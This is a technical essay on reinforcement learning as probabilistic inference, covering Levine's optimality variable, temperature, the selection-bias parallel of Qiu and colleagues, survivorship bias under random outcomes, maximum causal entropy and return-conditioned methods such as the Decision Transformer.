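
Levine's definition has a variant that divides reward by a positive number $\alpha$, the *temperature*, before taking the exponential:

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The objective becomes expected reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy. Lowering the temperature $\alpha$ shifts probability toward actions with higher reward. When it falls from 1 to 0.5, the probabilities of the three actions change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and expected reward rises from −0.425 to −0.149.

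As the temperature approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes and the ordinary objective of maximising expected return comes back. The worn engine shows the transition:

| Temperature | Probability of replacing the worn engine first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.507 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 |
| 0.02 | 0.993 |

If several trajectories tied for the highest return, the policy would continue to split its probability among them however low the temperature.

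Dividing every reward by $\alpha$ in advance has the same effect as using a temperature of $\alpha$, so temperature doesn't make the model more general. In ordinary reinforcement learning, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return, but in Levine's model it is equivalent to halving the temperature, so the agent chooses good actions more consistently. At a temperature of 1, an action whose $Q$ is one unit higher than another's is 2.72 times as probable.

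### Removing the optimality variable

Rewards must be non-positive so that the probability of failure, $1-\exp(r)$, is never negative. The calculation doesn't use this probability, though, because it assumes success at every step.

Levine therefore offers a version based on an *undirected* graph, which has no arrows from causes to effects. Each connected group of variables has a *factor*, a non-negative score for every combination of their values. Multiplying the scores and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities. Levine sets the score for a state, an action and $O_t=1$ to $\exp(r)$, and the score for $O_t=0$ to zero. Because scores can be larger than 1, the original engine rewards work without a shift. The four trajectories in the table have scores of 1.492, 0.741, 1.649 and 0.368, and rescaling them gives the same probabilities as before.

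Since $O_t$ can now only be 1, it is redundant. Levine also gives a version without it, which attaches the score $\exp(r)$ directly to the state and action. This is a *conditional random field*, a type of model also used to label sequences such as the words in a sentence. Levine credits this version to Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. All the results carry over, and Levine keeps the optimality variable only because it makes the derivation clearer. The inferred policy therefore doesn't require that an event of "success" exist in the world or that the agent represent one.

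### Where the idea came from

The connection between control and inference goes back to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper on the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving system from noisy measurements. Kalman noticed that the equations for the filter's uncertainty have the same form as those for steering a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost, with time reversed. According to *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (2021), textbooks noted this "duality" for its mathematical beauty until reinforcement learning researchers found that the relationship extends further.

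Extending Kalman's duality between control and estimation to nonlinear systems took decades. *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) identifies two obstacles. Kalman's equations turn a matrix in one problem into its transpose in the other, and a nonlinear function has no transpose. They also match the curvature of the cost function with the variance of the estimate, but if costs are negative logarithms of probabilities, the curvature should match the inverse of the variance. Todorov rebuilt the duality from this exponential relationship between probability and cost. *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024) distinguishes Kalman's "minimum variance" duality from the "minimum energy" duality implicit in much of the later work, and extends Kalman's version to nonlinear systems.

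Linear-quadratic problems also obscure the difference between inferring actions and optimising them because, as Levine points out, the maximum-entropy policy in such a problem is a bell curve centred on the best action. In other problems, the policy's average action need not be the best one.

Decision analysts reached a similar idea by another route. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, wanted to use existing probability software to make decisions. He replaced the utility of an outcome with a yes-or-no variable whose probability is the utility rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In his example, an unknown condition is present with probability 0.62, and the utilities run from −3 to 7:

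| | Utility if present | Utility if absent | Rescaled utilities | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.51 |
| Action 2 | −3 | 7 | 0 and 1 | 0.38 |

Action 1 has the higher probability of "yes", and undoing the rescaling gives its expected utility, 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. Because the rescaling is linear, the action with the highest probability of "yes" always has the highest expected utility. Cooper sets each action in turn and compares the probabilities, so the action prior doesn't matter. Levine instead sets the variable to "yes" and infers the action.

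In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) also inferred actions, treating them as hidden variables with a prior and conditioning on reaching a goal within a given number of steps. In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) objected that this requires fixing the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions doesn't generally maximise expected return.

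Toussaint and Storkey keep probability linear in reward, as Cooper did. A run ends after each step with a fixed probability, and only its final step can produce a yes-or-no reward. If the chance of ending is one minus the discount factor, the probability of "yes" is proportional to the expected discounted return. They search for the policy that makes "yes" most probable by alternating between inferring what would have led to "yes" under the current policy and using the result to improve the policy. In a 100-by-100-cell maze with unreliable movement, this produced the same policies as standard methods in all the cells the agent was likely to visit. So assuming an event can lead to ordinary reward maximisation, without an entropy term, when the event's probability is linear in reward and the calculation searches for the best policy.

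The exponential form came from optimal control. Todorov considered agents that directly choose the probabilities of the next state. The cost at each step is a state cost plus the KL divergence between the chosen probabilities and those of the uncontrolled system. He proved that the optimal costs match the solution of an inference problem in which a yes-or-no measurement gives the same result at every step. The probability of that result in each state is the exponential of minus the state's cost. This measurement is very nearly Levine's optimality variable, with costs in place of negative rewards. Todorov found matching inference problems only for a restricted class of control problems, and conjectured that other control problems may not have one.

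Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the KL divergence to whole trajectories. The optimal distribution over trajectories is the uncontrolled distribution multiplied by the exponential of minus the cost and divided by a normalising constant $Z$, and the optimal cost is $-\log Z$. In one test, they moved a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions, shifting one block at a time to a neighbouring position. They conditioned on the starting and final arrangements and inferred the moves in between. The first block was equally likely to go left or right, as the symmetry of the problem suggests. With six positions and 11 steps, exact inference would have needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, so they used approximations for larger problems.

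*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) works in the opposite direction, inferring reward from behaviour. Levine takes the term "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" from this line of work. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) compares Levine's model with active inference, a theory that explains both perception and action in the brain as approximate Bayesian inference.

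### Algorithms that use the model

Tables of $Q$ values work for engines with two states but not for robots, so practical algorithms train neural networks to approximate them. *Soft Q-learning* trains one network to predict $Q$. It repeatedly compares the network's prediction for a state and action with the observed reward plus the soft value of the next state, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It differs from standard Q-learning only in using the soft maximum. Exponentiating and rescaling $Q$ gives the policy, which is easy with a handful of actions. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is difficult even to sample an action from this distribution.

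*Soft actor-critic*, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets around this with a separate network for the policy. The critic network learns $Q$ for the current policy, with an entropy bonus for later steps. The actor network learns to choose actions with probabilities close to the rescaled exponential of $Q$. Improving either network changes the other's target. Levine lists better exploration and more stable training among the benefits of such algorithms.

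A later version of soft actor-critic from the same group adjusts the temperature during training to keep the policy's entropy near a chosen level, so engineers don't have to find a good temperature by trial and error. Two other variants, REDQ (2021) and CrossQ (2024), keep the entropy term. REDQ trains a group of critics and updates them many times per environment step, which lets it learn from less experience. CrossQ removes the slowly changing copies of the critic that earlier versions used to stabilise training.

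Many algorithms whose overall aim is to maximise ordinary return use the same mathematics within each update. They limit the KL divergence between the old and new policies so that a single batch of experience does not change the policy too much. Levine shows that each such update solves a maximum-entropy problem in which the old policy contributes to the reward.

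## How far the parallel between selection and reward goes

Qiu and colleagues came to the parallel while trying to get a program to split recordings of expert behaviour into reusable pieces, such as moving a kettle or opening a cabinet. They argued that the subgoal behind each piece is a selection variable. They remark in passing that Levine's treatment of reward has the same form, and an appendix compares the two graphs. The parallel between the probabilities is exact and gives a way to translate selection probabilities into rewards, but the causal claim about subgoals is much less certain.

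### The same place in the graph

| | Subgoal graph | Levine's graph |
|---|---|---|
| How the world moves | $s_t\to s_{t+1}\leftarrow a_t$ | $s_t\to s_{t+1}\leftarrow a_t$ |
| Extra variable | $s_t\to g_t\leftarrow a_t$ | $s_t\to O_t\leftarrow a_t$ |
| Links over time | $g_t\to g_{t+1}$ | none |
| Value conditioned on | the subgoal that the actions achieved | $O_t=1$ |
| Probability of that value | unspecified | $\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$ |

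In both graphs the extra variable is a collider, and the analyst conditions on it by considering only cases where it has a particular value. Neither graph has an arrow from state to action. An expert's actions do depend on the state, but in the graphs this dependence comes from the conditioning, just as two fair coins become dependent once somebody discards every pair that lands both tails. Qiu and colleagues accordingly hold that a policy describes an inference from states to actions rather than a direct causal relation.

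Their example is a person at home who might go on a picnic or to the cinema. A picnic requires shopping and then driving to the park, while a film requires looking up what is on and buying tickets. The actions bring about the picnic or the film, so the arrows run from the actions to the subgoal. The weather is a confounder because it affects both what the person does and what happens next, but the person's actions don't change it.

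### Selection probabilities as rewards

Let $w(s,a)$ be the probability that a step with state $s$ and action $a$ passes the selection, and suppose that a run enters the data only if every step passes. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the probability of a run before selection, its probability among the recorded runs is

$$p(\tau\mid S_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;p_0(\tau)\prod_t w(s_t,a_t)=p_0(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_t\log w(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

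In Levine's model, the probability of a run given success at every step is proportional to $p_0(\tau)\exp(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t))$. The two distributions are the same if

$$r(s,a)=\log w(s,a)=\log p(S=1\mid s,a)$$

| Probability of passing | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0 | −∞ |

The engine owner's (shifted) rewards can serve as instructions for a filing clerk who selects records. Imagine that many owners start with worn engines and choose at random whether to keep or replace them in each of two periods. The clerk checks each period of each record. A period in which the owner kept a good engine always passes, one in which the owner kept a worn engine passes with probability 0.45, and one in which the owner replaced the engine passes with probability 0.22. About 14% of the records pass both checks, and 52.5% of those begin with keeping the engine,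 the same figure that Levine's inference gave.

Halving every response rate in a survey doesn't change the mix of respondents. Subtracting a constant from every reward likewise doesn't change the inferred policy when all runs have the same length, because taking logarithms turns halving into subtracting a constant. Dividing rewards by a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability of passing, as if each record had to pass the same check twice. In the survey where high earners answered with probability 0.8 and low earners with probability 0.2, a second check would raise the ratio of their response rates from 4:1 to 16:1.

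Under hard selection, the reward is always 0 or −∞. Temperature then has no effect, because dividing either value by a positive number leaves it unchanged. Hard selection also can't rank failures, because they all get −∞. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the selection view to reasoning puzzles such as Sudoku, where a grid is valid only if every row, column and block passes a yes-or-no check. If validity is expressed as this kind of reward, a grid with one wrong digit scores the same as a grid filled with ones.

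The arrows between successive subgoals mean that the probability of achieving a subgoal can depend on the previous one. When it does, the matching reward does too. For example, the reward for opening a cabinet might be 0 after moving the kettle and −∞ before it. A reward function of state and action can express this only if the state includes the previous subgoal.

### What conditioning maximises

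The appendix also equates conditioning on success with maximising expected reward. In a deterministic environment, the most probable trajectory after conditioning is the one with the highest return, but the resulting policy maximises reward plus entropy, so it generally does not maximise expected reward.

Hard selection in a deterministic environment is an exception. Every surviving run has a return of 0, so a policy that matches the survivors always succeeds, and no policy has a higher expected reward. This may be why the equation looks natural to someone thinking about subgoals, which are either reached or not. But the appendix states the equation for rewards in general, where poor actions keep some probability. When outcomes depend on chance, even the most probable trajectory can mislead, because it may have succeeded by luck.

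### Looking for subgoals in recordings

Qiu and colleagues study *imitation learning*, in which a program learns from recordings of an expert's states and actions, here without any rewards. Suppose an expert at a crossroads sometimes turns left and sometimes right. A program that learns only how often the expert takes each turn will choose between them at random, so it helps to know which subgoal the expert was pursuing in each recording.

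The paper considers three ways in which a variable could link the state and the action at each step. It could be a confounder, an intermediate step or a selection variable. Three tests are meant to tell them apart:

- **State and action:** among steps with the same subgoal, the state and the action should be dependent. Holding a confounder or an intermediate step fixed would remove the dependence.
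- **Subgoal and next action:** among steps with the same next subgoal, the current subgoal and the next action should be dependent.
- **Subgoal and next state:** among steps with the same state and action, the subgoal should carry no information about the next state. The road responds to the steering wheel in the same way wherever the driver wants to go. A confounder like the weather would fail this test.

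Qiu and colleagues prove that a dependence in the state-and-action test is enough to establish selection. They assume that the variable has exactly one of the three roles, that it keeps that role at every step, and that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. In a relaxed version, they allow variables with different roles to act together and conclude that at least one of them is a selection variable. In another, they allow larger goals to select combinations of smaller ones, as when standing up, picking up the luggage and walking to the door together achieve the subgoal of leaving the house.

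They ran the tests on two kinds of data. In a driving simulation, the state is a car's position and heading, and the action is how fast it turns. They collected 100 trajectories, 50 for each of two paths that cross. The other data are artificial sequences of colours. In one set the colour changes every three steps, and in the other it follows one of two ten-step patterns. Both colour sets gave the same results:

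| Test | Selection predicts | p-value, driving (single-step) | p-value, driving (multi-step) | p-value, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | dependence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subgoal and next action | dependence | 10⁻⁷ | 0.008 | 0.00 |
| Subgoal and next state | independence | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a dependence at least this strong if the two quantities were independent. A tiny value is therefore evidence of dependence, while a large one means only that the test found none. The single-step figures are averages over separate tests for each time step, while the multi-step tests pool the time steps. All the results agree with what selection predicts.

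To find the subtasks, the program searches for short patterns that reproduce the recordings when placed at the right times. Penalties favour a small number of distinct patterns. The researchers set the number in advance, although they expect an upper limit would be enough. In the driving data, the program cut each trajectory into three pieces at the points where the paths cross. In the three-step colour data, it found every boundary between subtasks and almost never reported a false one.

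The hardest experiment used a simulated kitchen. In one demonstration, the robot moved the kettle, turned on the bottom and top burners, and opened the sliding cabinet. In the other, it opened the microwave, turned on the same burners, and opened the hinged cabinet. The program had to learn two new combinations of these subtasks, one of which was the kettle, both burners and the hinged cabinet. Qiu and colleagues trained their method five times, along with three others that also learn subtasks from demonstrations (H-AIRL, Directed-Info GAIL and Option-GAIL). Their method achieved a higher average return than the others on both combinations. It also worked on a task with five subtasks after demonstrations with four.

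This is decent evidence that the pieces are worth reusing, but we can infer little from it about whether a subgoal is an effect of the actions, because a program could benefit from labelled pieces whether subgoals cause actions or the reverse. In the trained program, the subgoal causes the action. The program picks the pattern whose opening is closest to the current state, then gives the state and the chosen subgoal to a neural network, which outputs an action.

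### A graph that the tests leave out

None of the three candidate structures describes an agent that chooses its action based on its current state and goal. The graph for such an agent has the arrows $s_t\to a_t\leftarrow g_t$, as well as $g_t\to g_{t+1}$ and the usual arrows into the next state. The paper doesn't include this graph, but it is easy to check with *d-separation*, the standard rule for reading independences off a graph. A path between two variables carries no dependence if it contains a conditioned variable that isn't a collider, or a collider when neither the collider nor anything it affects is conditioned on.

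Even with the subgoal held fixed, the state and the action are dependent, because a direct arrow joins them. The subgoal and the next action are also dependent, even with the next subgoal held fixed, because the subgoal affects the action, which affects the next state, which affects the next action. The subgoal affects the next state only through the action, so holding the state and the action fixed makes the subgoal and the next state independent.

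| Test | Confounder | Intermediate step | Selection | Goal as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Subgoal and next action | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Subgoal and next state | fails | passes | passes | passes |

An agent that acts on its goal therefore passes all three tests. The proofs rule out only the two listed alternatives, and even the relaxed versions assume that no arrow runs from state to action. Without this assumption, a dependence between state and action is no longer evidence of selection, because a direct arrow would produce it whatever the third variable's role.

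Qiu and colleagues generated the colour data by choosing a subgoal, setting the action to the difference between the state and the subgoal, and using the action to update the state. The subgoal therefore caused the action by construction, yet the data still passed the tests for selection. The subgoal-and-next-state test could hardly have failed, because the state and action together determine the subgoal exactly. Once they are fixed, the subgoal can't vary with the next state. That probably explains the p-value of 0.99, since p-values from a well-behaved test of independent quantities average about 0.5.

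For a single step, the two graphs can even produce identical data. Suppose that cars reach a crossroads from the south or the north, equally often. The road east leads to a market and the road west to a station. A driver from the south reaches the market by turning right, and a driver from the north by turning left. In one town, every driver tosses a coin to decide which way to turn, and an observer notes where the car ends up. In another town, half the drivers from each direction want the market and half want the station, and they turn accordingly. Both towns produce the same table:

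| From | Turn | Place reached | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| south | right | market | ¼ |
| south | left | station | ¼ |
| north | left | market | ¼ |
| north | right | station | ¼ |

In both towns, the direction of approach perfectly predicts the turn among cars that reached the market, so no statistical test on these records can tell the towns apart, whatever the sample size.

The graphs do make different predictions for longer recordings, but those predictions raise another problem for the selection graph. If the recordings include every run, the selection graph implies that states and actions are independent overall. The paper doesn't report a test of this, and we would expect an expert driver's steering to depend on where the car is. If the recordings include only runs that achieved their subgoals, the selection explains the dependence between state and action, but the graph no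 longer predicts the result of the subgoal-and-next-state test. The current subgoal and the next state both have arrows to the next subgoal, so selecting on the next subgoal makes them dependent. This problem doesn't arise if the state and action fully determine the next state, because the test then gives the right result for any graph.

In other work, the same research group treats direct causation as a serious alternative to selection. Zheng and colleagues can tell the two apart only under extra conditions on the surrounding variables. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* notes that, with only two measured variables, independence tests cannot distinguish among a hidden common cause, a direct effect and selection. No published reply to the subtask paper, which Qiu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, seems to have raised the point.

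Their argument from the picnic example is sound for the goal *achieved*. A person who acts differently achieves something different, so an arrow runs from the action to that goal. But the person may also have had a picnic in mind before going shopping, and an arrow then runs from the goal *held* to the action. The paper uses "subgoal" for both variables, since it also describes subgoals as guiding an agent's actions. Deng and colleagues' account has a similar ambiguity. In their general formula, the rules of Sudoku generate the puzzle and its answer, but in their worked example the digits determine whether each rule is satisfied.

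### Selecting records and choosing actions

Even where the arrows run into the extra variable, selection and assumed success differ. A researcher could test the claim that high earners answer surveys more often than low earners by comparing the answers with tax records, and might find it false. No evidence could test $O=1$ in this way, because it is a premise of the calculation. Another difference is that engineers choose the reward function, whereas researchers have to estimate selection probabilities and may not be able to.

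Records can show who was selected and who was not. A polling firm knows whom it invited and who never replied, and Heckman had data on women without jobs. Nobody has measurements of $O$, however. The filing clerk's checks would produce some, but only because the clerk turns the imagined event into a real lottery. Subgoals are an intermediate case, because a dataset can contain several of them and still omit all behaviour that achieved none.

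Selection also needs a population to select from. A survey has one, and is usually done to learn about it. In Levine's model, the corresponding distribution comes from the action prior, which is uniform for convenience. For an expert driver, it is hard to say what the population would be. Taken literally, the selection graph means that actions were independent of states until something discarded the unsuitable runs. The driving sequences that Qiu and colleagues plot last around 110 steps. If random steering had an even chance of keeping the car on its path at each step, about one run in 10³³ would last that long, so the 100 trajectories can't have been produced this way.

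Selection and reward differ most in what people do with the changed distribution. Selection changes a dataset, but discarding a low earner's questionnaire doesn't raise anyone's income. Researchers usually want to undo the change, which they can sometimes do by weighting each case by $1/w$, or $\exp(-r)$ in terms of reward. An engineer wants to keep the change, and so works out which actions would have gone with success and installs them as a rule for what to do next. Installing the rule is a separate step from conditioning, and it adds an arrow from state to action that the original graph lacked. The installed policy reproduces the distribution of successful runs in a deterministic environment, but not when some of the imagined successes depended partly on luck.

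### Goals as filters and goals as causes

A goal can therefore explain behaviour either as a filter that determines which behaviour we see or as a cause that determines what the agent does. Both explanations can fit the same records, but they imply different things about what would have happened in other circumstances.

*Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (Price and Wharton, 2023), a paper about quantum physics, illustrates this disagreement with an adapted story. A traveller and Death each choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and the traveller dies if they choose the same city. Anybody who interviews only survivors will find that travellers and Death always went to different cities. A survivor would be wrong to conclude that if she had gone to the other city, Death would have switched too. In that case she would have died, and nobody would have interviewed her.

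Now suppose that Fate guarantees the meeting. A traveller who had chosen the other city would have met Death there instead, so the correlation now supports a claim about what would have happened. Price and Wharton call the meeting a *constrained collider* because something outside the causal model fixes its value, or at least biases it.

A competent agent with a goal has a similar effect. If a driver who wants to reach the market comes from the north instead of the south, she turns left instead of right and still gets there. She can adjust her turn to the road she is on, but her turn can't affect which road that is. Suppose somebody forces her to turn right. If her arrival at the market were fated, she would have to have come from the south. In reality, a driver from the north who is forced to turn right ends up at the station.

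The crossroads example also shows why it matters where the goal is. Three drivers have come from the south, turned right and reached the market. The first tossed a coin and happened to reach the market, so an observer kept the record of her trip. The second followed a card that says "from the south, turn right; from the north, turn left". The third wanted to go to the market and looked at a map.

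| Change | Coin | Card | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comes from the north, and the coin lands the same way | turns right, reaches the station | turns left, reaches the market | turns left, reaches the market |
| She comes from the south, but the market and station have swapped places and the map is up to date | turns right, reaches the station | turns right, reaches the station | turns left, reaches the market |

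For the driver with the coin, the market is only a filter on the records. The driver with the card behaves as she does because somebody wanted drivers to reach the market, but that goal influenced whoever wrote the card, and she need not have it herself. The driver with the map does have the goal, and it is a cause of her turn. She might even use it as a filter, by imagining both turns and discarding the one that leads to the station, but it would still be a cause of the turn she makes.

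An engineer could use Levine's calculation to build either the card or the map reader. Running it once and installing the resulting table of actions would produce the card. The map reader would repeat the calculation at every crossroads, using the latest map and its goal. Both agents would make the same turns on the original roads.

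## Assuming success when outcomes depend on chance

Levine's calculation works well when each action always leads to the same outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, it can favour an action with a lower expected reward. For example, an agent might have to choose between two actions, Safe and Risky. Safe always gives a reward of −1. Risky gives 0 or −10, with probability ½ each, so its expected reward is −5.

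### How assumed success favours the gamble

The probability of success is $e^{-1}=0.368$ for Safe. For Risky, it is the average over the two outcomes, $\tfrac12e^{0}+\tfrac12e^{-10}=0.50002$. Starting from a uniform action prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{Risky}\mid O=1)=\frac{0.50002}{0.50002+0.368}\approx 0.576$$

Assuming success also changes beliefs about the coin. Given Risky and success, the probability of the lucky outcome rises from ½ to 0.99995. *Exact conditioning* means inferring actions from assumed success while letting beliefs about chance events change too.

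The coin is still fair when an agent follows the inferred policy, so the agent's expected reward is −3.30, compared with −3 for choosing between the actions at random and −1 for always choosing Safe.

The filing clerk would get the same numbers from 1,000 runs, half of them Safe and half Risky, by keeping each run with probability exp(reward):

| Run | Number | Probability of keeping it | Expected number kept |
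|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 0.368 | 184 |
| Risky, lucky | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Risky, unlucky | 250 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

Of the 434 surviving runs, 57.6% are Risky, and almost all of those were lucky. The survivors have an average reward of −0.42. An agent that copies their choices does far worse because it can't copy their luck, so it also suffers the losses that the clerk threw away. This is *survivorship bias*, like judging lottery tickets by interviewing only the winners. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) warns against confusing the states that successful runs visited with the states that an agent will visit by imitating them.

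### Where the optimism comes from

With chance events, the backward message for an action averages over the possible next states:

$$\beta_t(s,a)=\exp\big(r(s,a)\big)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s')$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\exp V_{t+1}(s')$$

The ordinary Bellman equation has the plain average of $V_{t+1}$ as its last term. This one exponentiates the values before averaging them, so the best outcomes dominate. If the coin toss decides whether Risky leads to a state worth 0 or one worth −10, Risky gets a $Q$ of log 0.50002, or −0.693, instead of the average, −5. Risky therefore scores higher than Safe, which has a $Q$ of −1.

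Making the bad outcome worse hardly changes this. With −1,000 in place of −10, Risky's $Q$ would still be −0.693. In general, if an action has probability $p$ of leading to no losses, its $Q$ is at least $\log p$, however bad the other outcomes are. Levine warns that such an agent may take extreme risks for some chance of a high reward.

Lowering the temperature makes this agent worse, although it brought the deterministic engine owner closer to the best policy. The last column of the table shows the effect of a repair described below.

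| Temperature | Probability of Risky, exact conditioning | Probability of Risky, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Control theorists have long studied agents that minimise the expected exponential of a cost. *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) interprets their behaviour as optimism or pessimism, depending on the weight in the exponent. According to *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024), the recursion for exact conditioning is similar, but not identical, to the one for risk-seeking control.

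Exact conditioning does raise the probability of the assumed event. The inferred policy succeeds 44.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for choosing at random. Russo proves that exactly imitating successful runs never lowers the success rate, even in random environments. But the success rate can rise while expected reward falls, because the probability of success is exponential in reward.

To fix this, Russo rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability of success, much as Cooper did with utilities. Safe then succeeds with probability 0.9 and Risky with probability 0.5. Conditioning on success gives Risky a probability of 0.357 and an expected reward of −2.43, which is better than choosing at random. The belief about the coin is still wrong, since every successful Risky run was lucky, but the policy no longer gets worse.

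### Paying to change the odds

The optimism also shows up in the *dynamics*, the probabilities of the next state. Given success, they become

$$p(s'\mid s,a,O_{1:T}=1)=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\exp V_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{x}p(x\mid s,a)\exp V_{t+1}(x)}$$

For Risky, this is where the 0.99995 comes from. Levine describes exact conditioning as assuming that the agent can influence chance events, with a penalty for departing from their true probabilities. An identity makes the penalty precise. Let $p_0$ be the distribution over trajectories before conditioning and $q$ any other distribution over them. Then

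$$\log p(O_{1:T}=1)=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[R(\tau)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)\Big\}$$

The best $q$ is the distribution given success. The maximisation lets $q$ change the coin's odds as well as the policy, although a real agent can change only its policy. Making a fair coin certain to land the right way adds log 2, or 0.693, to the KL divergence and removes an expected loss of 5. Risky's $Q$ of −0.693 is thus almost exactly minus this added KL divergence.

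### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair allows only the policy to change, so $q$ must be a distribution that some policy would produce under the true dynamics. The dynamics then appear in both $q$ and $p_0$, and they cancel in the divergence. Apart from a constant for the uniform action prior, what remains to maximise is expected reward plus entropy, as in the deterministic case. Solving this from the last step backwards gives the same soft value functions as before, except that the value of the next state is now a plain average:

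$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

Risky's $Q$ is now −5 and Safe's is −1. The policy chooses Risky with probability $1/(1+e^4)=0.018$, and its expected reward is −1.07.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation *variational inference*. It approximates a distribution by the closest member of a more restricted family. The maximum over the restricted family is a lower bound on the true $\log p(O_{1:T}=1)$. In the gamble, the bound on the probability of success is 0.187, while the true value is 0.434. In a deterministic environment, the bound equals the true value.

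Holding the dynamics fixed would not be enough if the KL divergence were taken in the other order. With the distribution given success first, the closest policy matches the action frequencies among the survivors, so it again chooses Risky with probability 0.576. Levine puts the policy's distribution first, which heavily penalises playing Risky because it often leads to losses that are almost absent among the survivors.

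### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart reached the same equations from the problem of imitating an expert. The imitating policy must match the expert's averages on chosen features, such as how often an engine owner replaces engines. Many policies usually meet this requirement, and Ziebart selects the one with the highest *causal entropy*, the sum over time of the policy's expected entropy in the current state.

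Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the solution by giving each feature a weight. The resulting policy satisfies Levine's repaired equations, with the weighted sum of the features as the reward. The repaired model starts with the reward and maximum causal entropy recovers it from behaviour, but both therefore give the same policy for the same reward.

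"Causal" means that each action may depend on the past and present but not on the future, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The restriction matters because the entropy of a whole trajectory comes partly from the policy's choices and partly from the environment. In a run of Risky, the coin contributes 0.693 nats. Maximising the total would favour actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy leaves out the environment's part, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy".

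Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long but reliable path to a goal, or a shortcut that sometimes ends in a state with a low reward. The older maximum-entropy method assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. Extending the method to random environments by multiplying in the transition probabilities produces exact conditioning, which makes the shortcut look better than it is.

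### What the repair gives up

The repaired policy is no longer the distribution of actions given that the run succeeded, and the filing clerk can't produce it by judging each run on its own rewards. To give Risky a probability of 0.018, the clerk would have to keep every Risky run with probability $e^{-5}$, whether it won or lost, because −5 is Risky's average. The clerk would then keep about 3.4 of the 500 Risky runs, half of which lost, alongside 184 Safe ones.

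The record of a single run doesn't contain that average. With several steps, the average also depends on how the agent will behave later, so the clerk would need to solve most of the decision problem before filtering any runs. The comparison with selection therefore holds only in a weaker form. The calculation still assumes success, but it leaves out some of what that assumption implies about the world.

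Levine finds the first version of the repair "a bit unsatisfying" for this reason, and gives the variational derivation as a better justification. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku, 2024) argues that planning is a distinct type of inference, which weights the entropy terms in the variational problem differently from the standard types. According to the paper, the types that earlier researchers used are adequate only when the environment has little randomness. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning in this sense equals ordinary inference plus an entropy correction. On either account, inference software can still plan, but it has to solve a modified problem.

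### Asking for a high return

Several groups have built systems that condition on success using recorded data. In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues proposed *upside-down reinforcement learning*, in which a program takes the desired return as input and predicts an action, the reverse of the many reinforcement learning programs that take an action as input and predict the return. In 2021, Lili Chen and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and called the result the *Decision Transformer*.

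A Decision Transformer trains on recorded runs. For each step, a program computes the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run. The network receives the recent returns-to-go, states and actions, and learns to predict the next recorded action. In use, a user enters a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. The network never estimates the value of a state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as closer to behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, with the desired return as an extra input. *RvS* (2021) placed such methods in a common framework where the extra input can also be a goal state.

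Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what these systems learn. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the recordings and $g$ the requested return. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the learned policy is

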